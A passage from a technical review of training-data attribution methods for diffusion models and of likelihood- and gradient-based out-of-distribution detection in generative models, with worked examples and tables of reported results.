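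A more basic problem is that the likelihood may hardly depend on which data the model was trained on. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed half of a large enough training set, the log-likelihood of a generated image was almost the same whichever half they removed. They relate this to work by Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024), who trained diffusion models on separate large datasets and got nearly identical images from the same starting noise. As with the 20 copies of one fact, the model depends on its data, but almost any part of that data can be replaced.

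### Comparing predictions instead of losses

Another objection is that the loss is the wrong thing to measure even when it changes. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusion Attribution Score* that the loss compares each model's prediction with the true noise, not with the other model's prediction. Suppose the true noise in two pixels is (0, 0), the original model predicts (1, 0), and the model retrained without x predicts (0, 1). Both losses are 1, so by this measure x has no influence, although the predictions are quite different.

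Their Diffusion Attribution Score, or DAS, estimates the average squared distance between the two predictions, which is 2 in this example. It approximates the retrained model with one step of Newton's method, which uses gradients and curvature much as an influence function does. In a small experiment, Lin and colleagues generated 60 images, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model, and generated the 60 images again. The distance between the old and new images correlated at 0.485 with the change in predicted noise, but only at 0.257 with the change in loss.

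They then computed the linear datamodeling score for generated images, using 100 noise levels. CLIP similarity compares images using a separate network trained on pictures and captions. ArtBench-5 contains paintings in five styles.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| TracIn | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| TRAK | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D-TRAK | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DAS | 0.24 | 0.33 |

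DAS is clearly the best of these, but a rank correlation of 0.24 is still low. D-TRAK comes second even though it replaces the loss with the squared length of the predicted noise, a choice that had no theoretical basis when Zheng and colleagues made it. Lin and colleagues argue that the replacement works because it leaves the true noise out of the comparison.

A squared distance is never negative, so DAS can rank training images by the size of their effect but can't separate proponents from opponents. The linear datamodeling score measures changes in loss, where the sign should matter. DAS may still do well on it because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues found, removing data from a diffusion model mostly raises the loss.

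### Predicting how the picture changes

Influence can also be measured by how the generated image itself would have changed if the model had started from the same noise but been trained on different data. This is more concrete than a change in the image's likelihood. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) estimates this change without using the network's parameters. Its method uses the score function, which gives the direction that increases a noisy image's probability fastest. A diffusion model learns this function and follows it to generate an image.

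For a perfectly trained model, the score function has an exact formula. It points from the noisy image towards an average of the training images, with the nearest ones counting most. This is the score function of a kernel density estimator whose bell curves are as wide as the current noise level. Giving a training image x a little extra weight changes the score function at z at the rate

(density at z of noisy copies of x / model's density at z) × (score function for x alone − model's score function).

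In the ideal case, the ratio in front is N times the share w(x) from the kernel estimator. The change is therefore largest when the training image x is close to z, and it points towards x. Scarvelis and Solomon add up these changes over all the steps of generation to predict how the final image will move.

To test this, Scarvelis and Solomon retrained models on a mixture with 10% new data and compared the predicted and actual changes in each generated image. For a model of celebrity faces, the new data were photographs resembling "an old man", and the median correlation was 0.46. For a model of handwritten digits, the new data were printed digits, and the median correlation was 0.31. A baseline that matched each generated image to images in the new dataset scored 0.04 and 0.15. When they fine-tuned the original models on the new data instead, the method's correlations rose to 0.66 and 0.51.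 The method gives a rough idea of the direction of change, but these tests added whole groups of images, so they don't show how well it predicts the effect of adding a single image.

### Unlearning the generated image

Several methods from 2026 are tested mainly by removing some training data, retraining the model, and regenerating images from the same starting noise. This works because random removal changes the images little. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, removed a random 40% of the training data, retrained a diffusion model from scratch, and got very similar images from the same noise. If removing a chosen set changes an image much more than random removal does, the set probably influenced that image.

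Their own method, MUCS, reverses the usual question. Instead of removing each training image and checking the generated one, it makes the model unlearn the generated image and checks which training images suffer. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the training data while pushing up the loss on the generated image, and stops when that loss is close to an untrained network's. Each training image then gets the score

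(new loss − old loss) / (new loss + old loss),

averaged over 100 combinations of noise and noise level. The influence-function formula gives some reason to expect this to work, because exchanging x and z doesn't change the estimate. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning z doesn't establish that x caused z, but cite earlier experiments in which the two effects correlated.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues return to gradients in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026). Their method, TID, estimates how much removing a training image would change the score function around the generated image. It is similar to DAS but uses K-FAC for the curvature, scales the gradients to equal length, and adds the same noise to both images. They also trained a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. TIDE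 takes milliseconds per image, which is less time than it takes to generate the image.

To compare methods, Liu and colleagues removed the training images that each method ranked in the top 2% for each generated image in a set, retrained the model, and generated the set again. The table gives the probability that an image changes more after this removal than after removing the same number of training images at random, averaged over four measures of similarity. A value of 0.5 means the method did no better than random removal. DINO is a separate image network, and MS-COCO contains photographs with captions.

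| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The newer methods are clearly better than DAS on the first two datasets. On MS-COCO, TID leads DAS by 0.05, but MUCS and TIDE lead DAS by less than the standard errors of about 0.02, and simply searching for similar images does as well as DAS. The test counts any change in the picture, whether the removed images supported the picture or worked against it. This suits TID because its scores, like those of DAS, are squared and so have no sign.

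Some small choices in the calculation had large effects. When Serrà and colleagues stopped using the same noise for every comparison, MUCS's results on MS-COCO fell by 19%. TID's result on CIFAR-10 fell by about 9% with the same change, another 9% when Liu and colleagues replaced its target with the training loss, and 6% when they kept the original gradient lengths. Using the kind of Gauss-Newton matrix that Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer lowered it by 5%, although differences that small could be noise. Restoring two correction factors from the exact derivation made almost no difference. TID is therefore a good way to rank training images, but its scores don't estimate how large a change removing one would cause.

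All of these methods score whole images. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) describes newer work that traces a single concept, or one region of a generated image, to the training data. That could make the results easier to understand, but even for a whole image, the top-ranked training images depend heavily on the method. When Serrà and colleagues compared different methods, almost no two shared more than 35% of their top-ranked images.

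## Why is likelihood alone a poor test for unfamiliar inputs?

The obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs with a generative model is to flag those with low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 for deciding when to distrust a neural network's output.

If anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs, flagging inputs with low density under the normal data gives the highest AUROC any detector can reach. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves this by extending an argument of Bishop's. The best score for telling two sources apart is the ratio of an input's density under one to its density under the other. Evenly spread anomalies have the same density everywhere, so only the density of normal data affects the ranking. But real anomalies are rarely spread evenly. An image picked at random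 from all possible images looks like static, whereas a detector usually has to catch ordinary pictures of unfamiliar subjects.

### House numbers that are "likelier" than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of SVHN's photographs of house numbers under the model. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

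New CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per dimension on average, and SVHN images of house numbers took only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number has a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A flow trained on photographs of clothing also assigned higher density to handwritten digits (1.83 bits per dimension) than to new photographs of clothing (2.96).

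The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few odd images don't explain this. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in a VAE and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows barely changed the result, and stopping training earlier wouldn't have helped either. When the datasets are swapped, however, a flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as it should.

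Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones doesn't solve the problem. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10, with low likelihood as the anomaly score. The AUROC was 0.16 when the anomalies were SVHN images and 0.88 when they were celebrity faces from CelebA. Reversing the score would raise the first to 0.84 but lower the second to 0.12.

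### Simple images get high likelihood

One explanation is that SVHN images vary less than CIFAR-10 images around roughly the same average. Suppose a model treats each of the 3,072 values in an image as an independent normal variable with a variance of 1. Inputs with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 sit closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher, so their average loss is lower by ½ × 3,072 × 0.2, or about 307.

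Nalisnick and colleagues show that roughly the same reasoning applies to a restricted kind of flow, whatever its parameters. This explains why flows trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to SVHN but not the reverse, since CIFAR-10 images are more spread out than SVHN images. It also implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, as happened for both datasets. Images of a single flat colour took just 0.589 bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

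The choice of training data has surprisingly little effect on how datasets rank by likelihood. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, trained flows and diffusion models on each of four image datasets, and the order of the datasets by likelihood was much the same each time.

They also calculate that all the handwritten digits in MNIST belong to a set of smooth images that takes up only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images of that size. If a model gave this set a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the average density inside it would still be 10¹⁰⁰ times that of a uniform distribution over the whole space. A model trained on clothing could therefore give digits an enormous density and practically never generate one.

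A common correction compares the model's likelihood with one derived from a general-purpose image compressor such as PNG, which also favours simple images. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised the autoregressive model's AUROC on SVHN from 0.16 to 0.86. But when they trained on TinyImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, and treated CIFAR-10 images as anomalies, the corrected score's AUROC was only 0.39.

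### Likelihood depends on how the data are encoded

A density is probability per unit of space, so it changes when the units change. Suppose a model of waiting times gives a wait of x minutes the density e⁻ˣ. A wait of 0.2 minutes has a density of 0.82, and a wait of 1 minute has a density of 0.37. If we record the logarithm of the wait instead, each density is multiplied by x. The two values become 0.16 and 0.37, so the shorter wait now has the lower density, even though the model and the waits are the same.

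An image's likelihood also depends on how its colours are stored. A computer can store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and value (HSV). For 20 CIFAR-10 images, Dauncey and colleagues found that switching from RGB to HSV changed the likelihood by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The difference between the smallest and largest changes is larger than the 1.08-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so whether a detector flags an image can depend on the colour format.

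A better model wouldn't remove this problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that using likelihood to find anomalies relies on strong assumptions that people rarely state. One is that anomalies are spread evenly, which can't be true in both RGB and HSV.

Influence doesn't depend on how the data is encoded, because it is the difference between two losses and the encoding adds the same term to both. Dauncey and colleagues prove that gradients with respect to the parameters don't depend on the encoding either, which is one reason to try these gradients as anomaly scores.

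### The most likely inputs almost never occur

In high dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost none of the probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence will practically never occur. Typical sequences have about 600 heads, because far more sequences have about 600 heads than have close to 1,000.

In a normal distribution with 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre, where it is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample. But more than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, in a thin shell with a radius of about √3,072, or 55.4. The shell's volume is so much larger than that of the region near the centre that it outweighs the lower density.

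Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that image models behave in the same way. Of all the inputs tried on the clothing model, an all-black image had the highest density, yet the model never generated one. They therefore propose the typicality test, which flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a single input z, the score is

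|loss on z − average loss on the training data|,

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood. For a batch of inputs, the test uses the batch's average loss. The threshold comes from drawing many batches of the same size from held-out normal data and finding a score that only 1% of them exceed.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of normal batches. It did much worse with a model trained on ImageNet, flagging 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. When Glow was trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped almost completely, so no batch size would have been large enough.

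A detector often has to judge one input at a time. The table gives single-image AUROCs from Wang and colleagues, who measured how far each image's likelihood was from the median likelihood of normal data. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | SVHN, low likelihood | SVHN, typicality | CelebA, low likelihood | CelebA, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive network | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
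| VAE | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Plain normal distribution | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Typicality fixes the worst failures but does worse on CelebA, where low likelihood was already a useful signal. It doesn't solve the encoding problem, because it still relies on the likelihood. The last row also shows that the failure on SVHN isn't limited to deep networks.

### No test works against every alternative

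*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which anomalies matter. Suppose a camera that should photograph all ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 photographs only frogs. Its pictures come from a different distribution, but each one is an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, so the fault would show up in a large batch but not in a single picture. For any particular detector, a source that sent only the normal images with the lowest anomaly scores would push the AUROC below 0.5.

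Zhang and colleagues attribute the SVHN failure to inaccurate models, not to typicality. There is good reason to agree, because if house numbers never occur in the data that CIFAR-10 represents, a perfect model would give them zero density in every encoding, and a likelihood test would catch them all. Le Lan and Dinh's warning applies when anomalies could also occur, however rarely, among normal data. A better model might therefore solve the SVHN problem, but it wouldn't make likelihood a reliable test for every kind of anomaly.

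### What detectors achieve without influence

By 2025, several detectors used information from diffusion models other than likelihood. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how uncertain the model is when it removes noise. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the model predicts their average. If small changes to the noisy image change that prediction a lot, the possible clean images vary widely. EigenScore measures this variation in the few directions where it is largest, at several noise levels, and flags images with unusually high totals.

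The theory behind it is weaker than Shoushtari and colleagues suggest. They prove that a model trained on normal data removes noise from foreign images less accurately than a model trained on those images would. This doesn't imply that the first model does worse on foreign images than on normal ones, and very simple foreign images might be easy for both models.

*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) divides the squared length of the model's score function by the curvature of the log-density. For the normal distribution above, this ratio is the squared distance from the centre divided by 3,072, so it is close to 1 on the shell. The method therefore tests typicality without needing the likelihood, by flagging inputs whose ratios are rare among in-distribution data. It takes the equivalent of about four passes through the network, while the other diffusion-based methods in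 the paper's comparison take 10 to 10,000.

Järve and colleagues use likelihood, but they train a diffusion model on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels, and flag inputs whose features have low density. The classifier learned from labels, so this method uses information that the other two don't.

The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of 100 other kinds of object. DDPM-OOD is an older method that adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and checks how much the image has changed.

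| Detector | Results from | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's likelihood | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.545 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Diffusion model's likelihood | Barkley and colleagues | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Typicality test | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.714 | 0.469 | 0.558 |
| Typicality test | Barkley and colleagues | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| DDPM-OOD | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.944 | 0.642 | 0.618 |
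| DDPM-OOD | Barkley and colleagues | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.536 |
| EigenScore | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| SCOPED | Barkley and colleagues | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 |
| Density of classifier features | Järve and colleagues | 0.933 | – | 0.865 |
| Nearest neighbours among the same features | Järve and colleagues | 0.927 | – | 0.897 |

The same method can get very different results in different papers. DDPM-OOD's AUROC on SVHN is 0.944 in one paper and 0.390 in another, a far bigger gap than the improvement either paper reports. This also makes the methods' averages hard to compare. EigenScore averages 0.869 over twelve pairs of datasets, and SCOPED averages 0.892 over nine, but two older methods reach 0.928 on the same nine.

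Results also vary with the settings and the data. When EigenScore uses the same noise levels for every pair of datasets, its average AUROC falls to 0.834, and its AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA falls from 0.700 to 0.448. The density of classifier features works well on CIFAR-10 but is close to chance, at 0.522, when the normal data are 200 ImageNet classes and the anomalies are similar photographs. Nearest neighbours reach 0.816 on the same ImageNet test.

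A simple method can also achieve a high AUROC on SVHN. Wang and colleagues predicted each pixel value from the preceding ones with a linear formula fitted to CIFAR-10, then checked whether the errors were correlated down the image. This test scored 0.95 on SVHN without a neural network. CIFAR-100 is therefore a more demanding test for an influence score, and the label-free result to match there is EigenScore's 0.884.

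## Does an example's influence on itself show that it is foreign?

Estimated self-influence depends only on an example's own gradient, so it can also be calculated for inputs the model never trained on. It detects some foreign images among both training examples and new inputs. But it also gives high scores to ordinary images that are bright or rare, and the results on new inputs vary widely with the model and its training data.

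### Self-influence as gradient size

With a single checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence is the learning rate times g(x) · g(x), the squared gradient norm. The influence function gives

self-influence of x ≈ (1/n) g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x),

which also measures the size of the gradient, but gives more weight to directions in which the training loss curves less. Replacing the Hessian H with the Fisher information matrix F turns this into 1/n times

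g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x).

Statisticians call this the score statistic, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1948 to test whether given parameters fit some data. F is computed from the gradients of samples drawn from the model, so the statistic compares an input's gradient with the gradients typical of those samples. Its average over random samples from the model equals the number of parameters.

For a training example, the formula estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if we removed it and retrained. For a new input, it estimates how much the loss on that input would fall if we added it to the training data and retrained. In the four-number model, F is 1, and the new inputs 2, 20 and −20 have gradients of 2, −16 and 24. Squaring these and dividing by n = 4 gives estimates of 1, 64 and 144. Adding the 20 moves the fit from 4 to 7.2 and lowers the loss on 20 by 46, so the estimate of 64 is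 too high. The other two estimates are too high by the same factor, so the formula still ranks the three inputs correctly.

In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) derive the statistic by approximating how much refitting the parameters would improve the total log-likelihood of the training data and the new input. They reason that a foreign input should require a bigger change to the model. For the input 20, the improvement is 25.6, and the approximation is half of 64, or 32. Likelihood regret, an earlier method for VAEs, measures something similar by refitting the encoder to each input. It processed about 2.5 images a second on one graphics processor, compared with about 110 for Choi and colleagues' method.

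*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) derives the same statistic from classical hypothesis testing. Three other classical tests also compare the current parameters with those that would best fit the new data. In the four-number model, all four tests give 256 for the input 20. But the other three require fitting the model to the new input, and the results were unstable when Bergamin and colleagues tried this for two of them with a few gradient steps.

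At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients add up to zero, but individual gradients can be large, as they are for the four numbers. The usual argument for using gradient size as an anomaly score is therefore only partly true. The argument is that training flattens the loss around the training data, so only foreign inputs should have steep gradients. Whether foreign inputs have larger gradients than normal ones has to be tested.

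### Foreign images in the training set

Kong and Chaudhuri tested self-influence as a way to clean unlabeled training data. They trained a VAE on MNIST digits mixed with 1,000 images from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, and another on CIFAR-10 mixed with 1,000 CelebA faces. For each mixture, they sorted all the training images by VAE-TracIn self-influence. They used only the last checkpoint, so the score was essentially the squared gradient norm. The table gives the area under the detection curve, which plots the share of added images found against the share of all images inspected.

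| Original data | Added images | Area, codes of 64 numbers | Area, codes of 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 from EMNIST | 0.858 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 from CelebA | 0.735 | 0.760 |

An area of 0.887 means that the average added image was 11.3% of the way down the sorted list, behind about 6,900 others. The average face was 24% of the way down, behind about 12,200. The corresponding AUROCs are about 0.89 and 0.77. Sorting therefore saves a lot of work over inspecting images at random, but someone cleaning the data would still have to inspect thousands of ordinary images.

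Sorting by loss might have worked just as well. Self-influence rose with loss in all of these VAEs, and Kong and Chaudhuri don't report how many added images the loss alone would have found. Results from Bergamin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that self-influence works better than loss for faces. They trained a hierarchical VAE, which has several levels of codes, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on faces from CelebA. The plain gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.52, depending on how they resized the faces, while low likelihood had 0.56 to 0.90. But that model had never trained on faces, so the comparison is indirect.

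The images with the highest self-influence were either hard to recognise or high in contrast, and those with the lowest had similar shapes or plain backgrounds. The score therefore partly measures how an image looks, so a high-contrast photograph that belongs in CIFAR-10 may rank above a foreign image with a plain background.

Kong and Chaudhuri also removed the top-ranked images from the mixture of MNIST and EMNIST, retrained the VAE and measured its loss on MNIST test digits.

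| Images removed | 0 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss (thousandths) | 4.24 | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.18 |

The loss fell by about 1.4%, and removing 1,024 images helped no more than removing eight. Every entry is below the baseline of 4.24, but all are compared with that single run, so the same pattern would appear if it happened to come out slightly high. Removing the same number of random images would have been a useful control. Even if the gain is real, it is too small to show that the top-ranked images did much harm.

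Foreign examples can also make one another harder to detect. The single 10 in the four-number data has a self-influence of 14, by far the highest. If the data contained five 10s instead, the fit would move to 7, each 10 would have a self-influence of about 1.4, and the 1 would have 5.5. A search by self-influence would then flag the 1. A thousand faces are more varied than five copies of a number, but each one still helps the model fit the others, and a larger group would presumably be harder to find.

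### Memorised images that are not outliers

A high self-influence means that little else in the training data supports an example, which isn't the same as the example being foreign. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, measured this by retraining VAEs instead of estimating it from gradients. They split the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and repeated this with ten different splits. Each image was therefore in the training data for 90 models and missing for 10. Its memorisation score is

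log(average probability under the 90 models) − log(average probability under the 10 models).

This is the image's self-influence, except that each run leaves out a tenth of the data and van den Burg and Williams average the probabilities before taking logarithms. The averaging probably inflates the scores, because nearly all of an average probability comes from the model that gives the image its highest probability, and the highest of 90 probabilities is usually greater than the highest of 10. If an image's log-likelihood varied between runs with a standard deviation of 50, its score would be roughly 45 even without any memorisation. The ranking of images is therefore more informative than the scores.

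On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Some of the most memorised images look odd, but others look much like the least memorised ones.

In their CelebA experiments, van den Burg and Williams called images with the top 5% of memorisation scores highly memorised. Images with low likelihood were more often in this group, but more than half of the group had ordinary likelihoods, within the central 90% of the range, when they were in the training data. Sorting the training data by loss would miss these images.

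In one extreme case, an MNIST digit had a log-likelihood of about −178 when it was left out of training and about −97, the average for images of that digit, when it was included. Training on the image made a far outlier look normal. The squared gradient norm at the last checkpoint could miss such an image too, because a model that fits an image well may have only a small gradient on it. Summing over earlier checkpoints might help, since the gradient was probably larger before the model had learned the image.

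The usual checks for overfitting don't rule out memorisation. With a learning rate of 0.001, the VAE eventually did worse on test digits than on training digits, and the highest memorisation score was about 210. With a learning rate of 0.0001, this gap did not appear, but the highest score was still about 80. At the higher rate, the top scores were already large before the gap appeared, so early stopping wouldn't have prevented all of the memorisation. Another common check is to search for generated images that closely resemble training images, but on CelebA its results did not correlate strongly with the memorisation scores.

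A highly memorised image may be foreign, or it may be the only example of something that belongs in the data, such as a face seen from an unusual angle. Deleting a foreign image would be right, but deleting the unusual face would make the model worse at rare faces. Van den Burg and Williams suggest giving the model a separate component that assigns a low probability to a very wide range of images. An odd image would then have a low likelihood whether or not it was in the training data, so its memorisation score would be low. In such a model, loss might be the better way to find foreign training examples.

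### The score statistic on new inputs

The model has not already adapted to a new input, so the remaining choice is how to measure the size of the input's gradient. Bergamin and colleagues compared the plain gradient norm with a simple version of the score statistic that keeps only the diagonal of F. This version divides each squared entry of the gradient by the average of that squared entry over the training data. The table gives AUROCs for single images. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN, and the two versions of the Glow flow were trained with different optimisers.

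| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN: plain norm | Score statistic | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10: plain norm | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.801 | 0.641 | 0.267 | 0.954 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.859 | 0.794 | 0.918 | 0.982 |
| Glow (Adam) | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.566 | 0.964 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.807 | 0.734 | 0.101 | 0.986 |

The plain norm is better in one direction but fails badly in the other, where its AUROC of 0.101 means that CIFAR-10 photographs nearly always had smaller gradients than the house numbers the VAE was trained on. The score statistic works in both directions, but it is unnecessary for models trained on SVHN, where low likelihood alone scored between 0.982 and 0.994.

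A normal distribution shows how a foreign input can get an unusually low score even with the exact F. Take 3,072 independent values with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that training fits the means and one shared variance. For an input at distance r from the centre, the score statistic is

r² + (r² − 3,072)² / 6,144,

where the first term comes from the means and the second from the variance.

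| Input | Term from the means | Term from the variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample | 3,072 | 1 | 3,073 |
| Less varied input (variance 0.8) | 2,458 | 61 | 2,519 |
| The centre itself | 0 | 1,536 | 1,536 |

Both unusual inputs have a lower total than a typical sample, so a detector that flags high totals would miss them. The variance term alone does distinguish both from a typical sample. It is the squared typicality score (the difference between an input's loss and the average loss) multiplied by a constant. A gradient can therefore contain the information that the typicality test uses, but we can lose that information when we sum the terms. This may be why the score statistic failed for the simple mixtures of normal distributions that Bergamin and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, where its AUROC on SVHN was only 0.33 to 0.35.

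They solve this by combining the score statistic with the typicality test. For each test, they calculate a p-value, the share of held-out normal images whose test statistic is at least as high as the new image's. Fisher's method then adds −2 log p for the two tests. If the tests are independent, p-values of 0.04 and 0.04 combine to about 0.012, and p-values of 0.04 and 0.5 to about 0.098. So an image that is moderately unusual on both tests counts as more suspicious than one that is just as unusual on only one.

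Of five models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the combination beat both of its components for three, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.87. For PixelCNN++, the plain gradient norm did better than the combination. On CIFAR-100, the combination's AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59, and no single gradient score did better. EigenScore, the diffusion-based detector from the previous section, reached 0.884 on the same pair of datasets.

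Small choices changed the results a lot. Two checkpoints of the same flow, with the same test likelihood, had AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.689 for the score statistic on SVHN. When Bergamin and colleagues shrank the CelebA faces with three resizing methods, the score statistic's AUROCs for one flow were 0.656, 0.787 and 0.929. Resizing changes how sharp the faces are, so a detector may respond to sharpness as much as to the faces themselves.

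### Treating each layer separately

Summing the squared gradient norm over the whole network also hides information when layers differ in scale. Suppose the squared norm is normally about 20,000 in one layer and about 1 in another. An input that raises the second to 20 increases the total by less than 0.1%, even though 20 is far outside that layer's normal range.

Choi and colleagues calculate the score statistic separately for each layer, using EK-FAC to approximate F. They standardize each layer's result by its mean and standard deviation over the training data, and use the highest value as the anomaly score, which they call ROSE. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE had an AUROC of 0.907 on SVHN, compared with 0.081 for low likelihood. On CelebA the figures were 0.778 and 0.428. This is the best evidence that a gradient can contain information that the loss doesn't.

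ROSE also clearly fails in some cases. The same VAE barely separated CIFAR-10 from LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and other scenes (0.526). On handwritten digits, a VAE trained on images of clothing reached 0.995, but a Glow flow trained on the same images reached only 0.562. The 0.907 on SVHN came from a VAE of standard width, and VAEs with half, twice and four times that width scored lower, between 0.809 and 0.851.

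Choi and colleagues also changed the brightness of the CelebA faces. ROSE's AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.98, while that of some detectors trained on distorted images dropped almost to zero. Yet ROSE did worst on faces at or slightly below normal brightness, and better on very dark or very bright ones. Some of its success may come from detecting unusual brightness, which a much simpler test could do.

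The method of Dauncey and colleagues drops F and learns what is normal for each layer:

1. Compute the log-likelihood gradient for each of a set of held-out normal images, and take the squared norm in every layer.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of this norm, separately for each layer.
3. For a new image, measure how many standard deviations each layer's value is from its mean. Square these distances and add them up.

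Because the distances are squared, a gradient that is too small raises an image's score as much as one that is too large, whereas ROSE flags only large gradients. In the normal-distribution example, this method would treat the means and the variance as two layers and give both unusual inputs high scores.

Dauncey and colleagues present the method as an approximation to the score statistic. Storing the full F for their flow, which has about 44 million parameters, would take 7,700 terabytes, so they treat F within each layer as a single number. They justify this by noting that the diagonal entries they sampled were on average about five times as large as the others. This is weak support, because a layer with 1,000 parameters has 999 off-diagonal entries in each row, which together can outweigh the diagonal entry. The method could still work even if the approximation is poor, because it learns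 the normal range of each layer from real images.

### Why the encoding doesn't matter

Changing how inputs are encoded doesn't change the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. The new encoding multiplies each input's density by a factor that doesn't depend on the parameters, so it adds a term to the log-likelihood whose gradient is zero.

In the earlier waiting-time example, let the density be λe^(−λx), with λ = 1 after training. The gradient of the log-likelihood is 1/λ − x, which is 0.8 for a wait of 0.2 minutes and 0 for a wait of 1 minute. Recording the logarithm of the wait instead of the wait itself adds log x to the log-likelihood. This changes which wait has the higher density but leaves both gradients the same.

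This guarantee applies to a single model described in two ways. A network trained from scratch on HSV images would probably learn different parameters and have different gradients from one trained on RGB images. The change of encoding must also be reversible. Shrinking a photograph isn't, so the large effect of resizing that Bergamin and colleagues found doesn't contradict the guarantee. A score that doesn't depend on the encoding can still be poor at detecting anomalies.

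### Wins and failures against typicality

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of five image datasets and tested them on the other four, for 20 pairs in total. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs, and ImageNet32 contains small versions of ImageNet photographs. Computing the diffusion model's full likelihood would take about a minute per image, so they used only the last step of noise removal. The table averages the single-image AUROCs over the four foreign datasets.

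| Training data | Flow: typicality | Flow: layer-wise gradients | Diffusion: typicality | Diffusion: layer-wise gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.848 | 0.980 | 0.832 | 0.976 |
| GTSRB | 0.611 | 0.948 | 0.503 | 0.661 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.565 |
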